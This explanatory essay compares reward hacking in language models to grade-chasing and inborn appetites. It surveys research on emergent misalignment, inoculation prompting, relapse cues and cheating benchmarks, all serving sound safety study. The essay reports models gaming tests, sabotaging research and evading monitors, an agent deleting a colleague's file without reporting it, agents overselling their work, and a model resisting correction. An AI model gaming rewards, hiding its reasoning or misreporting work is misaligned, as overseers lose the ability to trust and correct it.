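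Developers worry about reward hacking because bad behaviour that a model learns in one setting can spread to unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a link between learning to hack and worse behaviour, including deception and sabotage of research. They used the company's own kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and the grader sees only the answer. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues write in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that telling the model during training that hacking was allowed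 substantially reduced the spread from hacking to other bad behaviour, and that Anthropic has used the method in training its own models.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained a model further using human feedback, the usual way to make a chatbot helpful and polite. Afterwards the model still misbehaved, but only in certain contexts. A developer who tested it only in other contexts could wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

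Giving a model permission to hack during training does not always stop it from hacking afterwards. In the number game, Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced hacking in the finished model without ending it, and that the model learned the game less well than with GRAFT. When they made only half of the puzzles hackable, the two methods did equally well. They also tried preventative steering, which strengthens an internal pattern linked to hacking, but only during training. This too reduced hacking without eliminating it.

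Inoculation prompting works much like an open-book exam. Pupils who look up answers in such an exam are doing what the teacher allowed, so they do not practise deceiving anyone. The explanation also resembles psychologists' account of overjustification, because permission, like a promised prize, supplies an outside reason for the behaviour. When a model has permission to hack, the hack does not have to reflect dishonesty. The model does not need to reason about its own motives for this to work.

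### Bad behaviour that comes back

Dubiński and colleagues found that with several remedies for emergent misalignment, bad behaviour can still return when a prompt resembles the original training. They asked models questions such as how to make a quick buck, and used other models to judge whether the answers were harmful or hostile. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program.

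| What the model learned from | Bad answers, no cue | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fishing, seafood or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Almost 0% | 0.4% |
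| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Almost 0% | 7.1% |

The recipe experiment shows how specific the cue can be. The model gave no bad answers when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues think real training could have similar effects, because a few bad examples can slip into a large, mostly good set.

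GPT-4o learned to misbehave from training on insecure code and stopped after training on good chat answers, but a very small amount of the bad behaviour returned when the prompt looked like code. This closely resembles renewal, the return of an extinguished response when an animal is back in the place where it learned it. The experiment is also evidence that retraining works, because ten thousand good answers removed nearly all of the bad behaviour even when the prompt looked like code.

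Inoculation prompting produced larger relapses. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with no added instruction, most of the ten models trained this way almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so in 31% of answers. When the researchers restored the instruction, the inoculated models gave the name in nearly all answers. They also gave it in a substantial share of answers when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning but shares most of the words. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour returned only with instructions very close to the original.

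These models learned by imitating text from another source, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues made one experiment more like reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself, following an instruction to answer wrongly. It later misbehaved in 11.6% of answers when given that exact instruction, and in none when the instruction was merely similar or said the opposite. When the false answers came from another model, GPT-4.1 misbehaved in 21.6% of answers to the exact instruction. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way. Including written reasoning in the training examples reduced misbehavior further but did not eliminate it.

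None of these experiments measured reward hacking after reinforcement learning, so they only suggest what a company using inoculation prompting should expect. Still, the training cue may not be rare in practice. If a model was trained with prompts saying that exploiting tests is allowed, a hurried user who tells it to get the tests to pass by any means may use nearly the same words.

### Teaching the reasons

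Developers can also teach a model why good conduct matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut a model's own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits. Audit tests revealed the same pattern in Kentucky schools.

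The test covered misbehaviour in general, so the results do not show that a model taught this way would resist a reward for hacking. When Khursheed and colleagues offered such a reward, their small model learned to hack despite its constitution. Mastery teaching and honour codes have had similarly partial success against student cheating.

### Satisfying the want

The remedies so far try to prevent a model from wanting high scores, or to stop it from acting on that desire. Some AI safety researchers propose satisfying the desire instead. People have strong appetites for food, but most who have enough to eat do not steal it. If a model wants a high score, developers can give it one at almost no cost, and they can promise to do so if it does not cheat.

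Suppose a task is so hard that honest work succeeds 10% of the time, while a hack always passes unless a monitor catches it, which happens 20% of the time. Ordinary scoring gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure or a detected hack, so honest work earns 0.1 on average and hacking earns 0.8. Suppose developers instead give 0.9 for any attempt in which they catch no cheating, and another 0.1 for success. Honest work then earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on average, while hacking still earns 0.8. But if the monitor caught only 5% of hacks, hacking would earn 0.95 and remain the better choice. This scoring favors honest work only if the chance of detection is large compared with the extra reward the model could gain from an undetected hack.

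Developers would also need to know what the model wants. They could offer it choices and see what it gives up to get something else, but it may not believe their promises, or may hide a want it expects them to disapprove of. A model that also has a more ambitious aim, such as gaining power, might turn to that once it has all the score it wants. And a model might work less hard for the last 0.1 of the score.

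The apparent fall in effort at Wellesley supports that last worry. The year-long trial of sweeteners is more encouraging, because satisfying the taste for sweetness did not strengthen it. So far, though, the case for satisfying models rests on argument, not on experiments with reward hacking.

### What has changed in released models

The best recent models rarely cheat in some tests where their predecessors often did. But before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR tested it with tools that let it work as an agent, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated before, the news site Forkast reports. METR's definition of cheating included exploiting bugs in the test to do better.

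OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as a large improvement. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI had made changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining text to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change.

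OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, and when instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor that relies on written reasoning might therefore flag Astra less often than Sol even if the two behaved equally badly.

In one test, OpenAI planted an illegitimate shortcut in difficult security problems. Sol went for the shortcut more than half the time and Astra never did, but Astra's reasoning mentioned how it would be graded in about half of its attempts. Astra's advantage over Sol was also much smaller in more realistic office tasks. Critics therefore suspect that OpenAI trained away the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack but left the underlying tendency in place. Coaching pupils on last year's questions would produce a similar pattern, with large gains on familiar material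 and smaller ones elsewhere.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that provides an outside comparison of models. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

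| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. A low average can also hide a strong tendency to cheat in particular circumstances. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company, with Opus 5.5 below Opus 5 and every Gemini 4 model below Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models differ in more than their training against hacking, so the comparison shows that low rates are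 possible but not how to achieve them.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself. It also keeps its test questions private so they do not end up in training data, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test.

### When a model suspects a test

A low rate of cheating on a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model could pass a test for cheating by guessing what the test was for.

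A cheating rate near zero in testing is reassuring only if testers also know how often the model suspected a test. Suppose a model never cheats when it suspects a test, and it cheats in 0.8% of tests overall. If it suspects half of the tests, it must cheat in 1.6% of the rest. If it suspects 95% of them, it must cheat in 16% of the rest, and it would cheat at that rate in similar real work if nothing there made it suspicious. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model may be honest in tests for reasons that also apply to real work.

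A model that suspects it is being tested does not always look better as a result. In one of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test was measuring and was completely wrong roughly 70% of the time, according to Forkast. A model might also cheat more freely in a test because it thinks nobody will be harmed. High cheating rates in tests, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash's, therefore show that a model will cheat in at least some circumstances, but may not predict how often it cheats in real work.

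Testers can also miss cheating simply because their monitoring tools don't detect it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read the full record of a test and label any action that broke the rules. AISI compared the model's labels with examples that people had identified, and it treats its rates of cheating as minimums because the model may miss some cases.

Real work would be the best place to measure improvement. Transluce studied real coding sessions, but did not compare models before and after a remedy. OpenAI's simulation comes closer, because it started from tasks its staff had given to agents. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the simulation, while attempts to use the planted shortcut disappeared in the shortcut test. The shortcut test therefore probably exaggerates how much better Astra behaves.

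## Where both comparisons fail to fit

Comparing a model to a student, or to someone with a sweet tooth, requires deciding which parts of its training correspond to genes, grades and so on. The table gives the nearest match for each part of a person's history, mostly following the pairing Byrnes uses in his argument for lifetime learning.

| In a person | Nearest match in a language model | Where the match breaks down |
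|---|---|---|
| Genes | The architecture (the plan of the network) and the code that trains it | Engineers write the code on purpose. |
| Inborn rewards | The reward function, which gives each attempt a score | Inborn rewards are part of the brain and last for life. The reward function is outside the model, and developers change it from task to task. |
| Upbringing | Pretraining, then training on example answers | A child acts and feels the results from the first day. A model in pretraining only predicts text that others wrote. |
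| Grades | The scores in reinforcement learning | A student sees the grade. A model usually doesn't see its score. |
| The student | The finished model | The student goes on learning. |

A person has both inborn rewards and grades, but a model has only the score to correspond to both. A grade changes a student indirectly, by bringing praise or relief that already feels good. The score is used directly in the formula that updates the model's weights, so in that respect it resembles an inborn reward such as sweetness. But it is also an outsider's imperfect measure of good work, like a grade. Either comparison can therefore seem natural, depending on which property of the score one has in mind.

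Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two layers in people. The inborn reward function stays fixed, while experience shapes a person's desires to fit it. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what someone wants, but trying a new activity and enjoying it does. A sweet tooth belongs to the first layer, and the desire for ice cream or good marks belongs to the second. A language model's weights contain only the second layer. The first is in the grader, which the company doesn't include when it releases the model.

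Some parts of a person have no counterpart in a language model. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, which may train different parts of the cortex. A model's attempt often gets a single number. A model also has nothing like the bodily state that made salt attractive to Robinson and Berridge's rats.

Inborn rewards can also respond to thoughts. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he secretly vaporises a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. A pupil who copies an answer without being seen may feel bad for a similar reason, but a grader that misses a language model's hack gives it full marks.

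Pretraining has no good counterpart in a person. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive points out that a model starts from random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions wired to its senses and muscles. The model then needs trillions of words, far more than anyone hears or reads. Amodei places both pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says that developers are building ghosts rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet.

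### An appetite underneath the grades

People aren't born wanting good marks, but the wish for them may depend on something inborn. Byrnes thinks the human brain has a built-in reward for approval. People feel good when someone they like or admire is pleased with them, and just imagining it gives them a little of the same feeling.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes considers an 18-year-old who signs up for a chemistry class because they want to be a doctor in 15 years. The student has never been a doctor, so being one cannot have rewarded them yet. Something must make the class attractive now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always approval, real or imagined. He explains saving for a car the same way. The saver feels proud straight away and probably tells friends about the plan.

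What wins approval depends on whom a person admires. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 2* that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. He thinks the drive for approval can make people helpful, but can also make them compete for credit, sugar-coat bad news and pretend not to notice problems.

If Byrnes is right, the comparisons to grade-chasing and to a sweet tooth are compatible, because grade-chasing is a learned way of satisfying an inborn appetite. It would resemble a child's interest in the ice cream van, which depends on a liking for sugar. If a school abolished marks, its pupils would stop pursuing them but would still want approval and look for it elsewhere, so only the underlying desire would outlast the reward.

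Byrnes's account is partly guesswork. He says that, as far as he knows, the groups of brain cells he has in mind have not yet been discovered. Butler's finding that praise affected pupils more like a grade than like a comment supports him indirectly. But grades also lead to university places and better-paid jobs, which someone could want without caring much about approval.

The two comparisons still differ. Grade-chasing should fade if marks stop bringing approval, but the link between sugar and pleasure can't be broken in the same way. The objection mainly shows that developers need to know whether a model seeks a high score for its own sake or for something else the score brings. If a model hacks because of something like a wish for approval, closing one loophole will leave that wish in place.

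Whether a language model could have such a wish is less clear. Byrnes expects an AI trained purely by reinforcement learning to lack it unless programmers put it in. He imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want someone to notice it following the rules, but would take no pride in following them.

Language models might be different because they learn from human text, which is full of pride, shame and attempts to impress. Byrnes agrees that the models behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. Pessimists call this behaviour fake or fragile, and he says he does not know who is right.

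In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argues that models get most of their abilities, and much of their niceness, from imitating people. He gives a made-up example in which imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, imitation contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. He thinks more reinforcement learning gradually dilutes the niceness.

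A reader objected that some bits of information matter much more than others. Which pastry a bakery is famous for has nothing to do with a model's goals, but a small change to those goals could matter enormously. Neither Byrnes nor his readers could say how fast the niceness disappears.

Even if pretraining teaches a model to act as if it wanted approval, the model has copied the behaviour without the reward that produces it in people. Approval keeps feeling good to a person, so it keeps reinforcing whatever earned it. The model's imitation has no such reinforcement and may be closer to a learned habit than a desire, so later training can wear it away. This fits the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, in which rewards for hacking overrode much of a model's earlier character training.

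### If a conversation is the lifetime

Buckman compares pretraining to evolution and the use of the finished model to a lifetime. A broader version of this view counts all training, including reinforcement learning, as evolution and each conversation as one life. Every conversation starts from the same weights, much as every baby starts from a human genome, and what the model learns in a conversation is normally lost when it ends. Amodei's remarks partly support this view. He says models adapt very well within a long conversation, and places this ability between short-term and long-term human learning.

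On this view, everything in the weights is inborn, so if a model hacks at the start of a new conversation, its hacking counts as an appetite, even if it came from reinforcement learning. The models that learned to cheat at Wordle over several games would be the ones that resemble grade-chasing students. Retraining would be further evolution, which can remove an appetite, as it did when cats lost their taste for sugar.

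The view also weakens one of Pope's objections to the appetite comparison. He pointed out that nobody alive today first learned on the savannah and then moved to a world of supermarkets. But a model also starts fresh in each new conversation, with old drives in new surroundings.

However, counting reinforcement learning as evolution makes the question of how hacking forms much less informative. Natural selection, too, can favour a liking only after that liking has helped animals survive or reproduce. Finding that exploits had to earn reward before hacking spread would therefore no longer support the comparison with grade-chasing over the one with the sweet tooth.

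Training also differs from evolution in what it passes on. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* relates Patel's point that DNA has so little room that evolution mostly hands down a way of acquiring knowledge. Pretraining puts the knowledge itself into the weights. A child who works out how to open a biscuit tin will not have children who are born knowing how. In reinforcement learning, though, a successful attempt makes the steps the model took more likely in later attempts, so a trick discovered in one attempt can pass directly to all later ones.

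### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Students know about grades and can picture them. Graham's history student, for example, decides what to read by imagining the exam. A model can learn to hack its reward without any such knowledge or imagining, according to the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout.

Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward changes a learner but need not be what the learner wants. The update formula makes whatever scored well more likely, but it doesn't require the model to start wanting high scores.

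In a later essay, Turner separates two things that people call reward hacking. One is finding an unintended way to get a good score, such as writing the expected answers into a program. The other is pursuing the reward for its own sake. Suppose developers reward an agent for eating pizza. If the agent pursued reward for its own sake and could have only one of the two, it would reliably choose the reward over the pizza. Turner thinks nearly all the hacking seen so far is of the first kind, and notes that the models in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* almost never rewrote their own reward function.

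Since 2022, Turner has become less confident that language models won't make reward their main goal. People come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system, so reward is unlikely to become their main goal. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about clever AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could strengthen those ideas if they helped a model score well. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model that tampers with its reward and reliably prefers that reward to finishing the task.

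A model's written reasoning does not easily show whether the model wants reward for its own sake. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may want the reward itself or something the reward would help it get. It may also be imitating AIs it has read about, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is harder to explain as a collection of habits, because models changed their programming style after learning what a grader would reward. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one of the researchers insists that models adapt to what they believe the grader will reward. The same discussion includes the opposite suggestion, that a Claude model was "just obeying an overpowering urge", which sounds more like an appetite. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that reinforcement learning can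 produce models that understand how they will earn reward and go to extremes to get it, unless other training counteracts this.

Whether the model can see its score seems to matter. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, used reinforcement learning in an artificial setting called MoneyWorld, where a model could see a display of its own payoff, such as a balance or score. It learned to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of its real task, even in kinds of task it had not been trained on. When the researchers changed which actions raised the displayed payoff, the model's behaviour changed too. It even gave up safe actions it otherwise always took, although it had been trained only on harmless tasks about money. It went back to the safe actions when the display was hidden, and models that had never seen the display stayed honest.

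This looks much like a student who works for marks. It does not refute Turner, because following a number on a screen is different from aiming for the signal that updates the weights. But it suggests that models become more like grade-chasers when they are shown their scores. A model that hacks without ever being shown a score may be more like the pupils who typed 1, 2, 3, 4 into their tutoring software until it let them move on, a behaviour that could easily become a habit.

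Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes using exploits out of habit from pursuing a high score. It adds that a model might instead want developers to keep using it. Such a model would accept a lower score if that made its release more likely, as a student might accept a lower mark to secure a university place.

### The school as developer

Pupils who are taught to the test, like the third-graders in the 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues, may not have gamed anything themselves. A school under pressure to raise test scores is more like an AI company that chooses training tasks with a benchmark in mind than like a model.

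Suppose a company trains a model mostly on the kinds of problem that a benchmark contains. The model may solve them all honestly but do much worse on other work. Its score would be inflated, as a school's is when its pupils learn little beyond the tested topics. Yet the model might not exploit a loophole even if it were given one.

Score inflation can happen without anyone craving high scores. An engineer might compare two versions of a model on a benchmark, keep the better one, and repeat this a hundred times. Some of those choices will favour a version that suits the benchmark without being better in general, and their effects add up. A gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work is therefore weak evidence that a model is disposed to hack. Tests like *ImpossibleBench*, where passing requires cheating, are better evidence because they measure whether the model cheats when it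 can.

Developers can also set bad exams. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, 1a3orn writes that the research organisation Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a difficult, expert-reviewed mathematics test. The test wasn't meant for training, but a model trained on such problems could score on the faulty ones only by getting round the grader. In a school, whoever wrote the answer key would be at fault.

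Redwood Research recommends something like an audit test, in which developers keep some of their best checks out of training and use them only to evaluate the model. But if those checks keep finding misbehaviour, the company has to either release a model it knows is flawed, train the model against the warning signs and risk merely hiding the problem, or fall behind its competitors.

*We need to RL less* urges companies to give up the last few per cent of improvement on their measures. One reader explained why they might refuse, after asking the model Fable how part of a video game worked. Nobody online seemed to know, but Fable found and downloaded 84 megabytes of the game's code, read through it and worked out the answer. Customers will pay for such persistence, so a company that trains less hard may lose them. Similarly, a school cannot lower the stakes of a state test by itself.

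### The addict and the employee

1a3orn calls the recent behaviour of AI models "addict-like", and Che and Wu describe their models as addicted to the payoff display. Addiction combines parts of both comparisons, because people acquire it within a lifetime but it works through inborn rewards and can be very hard to lose. Learned dispositions are therefore not always easy to remove. If the comparison holds, models should also relapse when an old cue returns, which resembles what Dubiński and colleagues found after retraining.

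The comparison with addiction fits less well in other respects. Che and Wu's models behaved safely again once the display was hidden, whereas an addict may go looking for the drug. Many addicts want to stop because addiction interferes with other things they care about, but a model can hack without any such conflict. Heavy drug use also tends to make people less capable, which limits the harm they can do, while the training that teaches a model to hack may make it more capable.

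Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. In principle, a model could protect itself the same way, since training cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. Byrnes points out that this would be good if the model already had good aims. A model with bad aims could use the same method to avoid correction.

The other alternative is an employee in an organisation that rewards appearances. *We need to RL less* repeats a remark that *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers, shows how strong pressure makes people abandon their principles for reward. The post's author admits they have not read the book. The comparison fits the coding agents in Transluce's study that oversold their work, since an employee who wants to look successful might also describe a job as more complete than it is.

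A good software engineer can tell a manager that they are stuck or that a request is a bad idea, ask for clarification, or deliver something slightly different and explain why. 1a3orn points out that a stuck model often has no boss to tell. Many different contractors and companies also design training tasks, and 1a3orn suspects that they reward different responses to the same difficulty. Without a consistent lesson about when to go back to the user, a model may learn to press on regardless. This could also explain why some users complain of constant cheating while others never see it, if their work resembles tasks from different suppliers.

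The employee comparison suggests consistently rewarding models for reporting problems as a practical remedy. But it has the same difficulty as the grade-chasing comparison, because employees who work for appearances usually want approval, status or money too.
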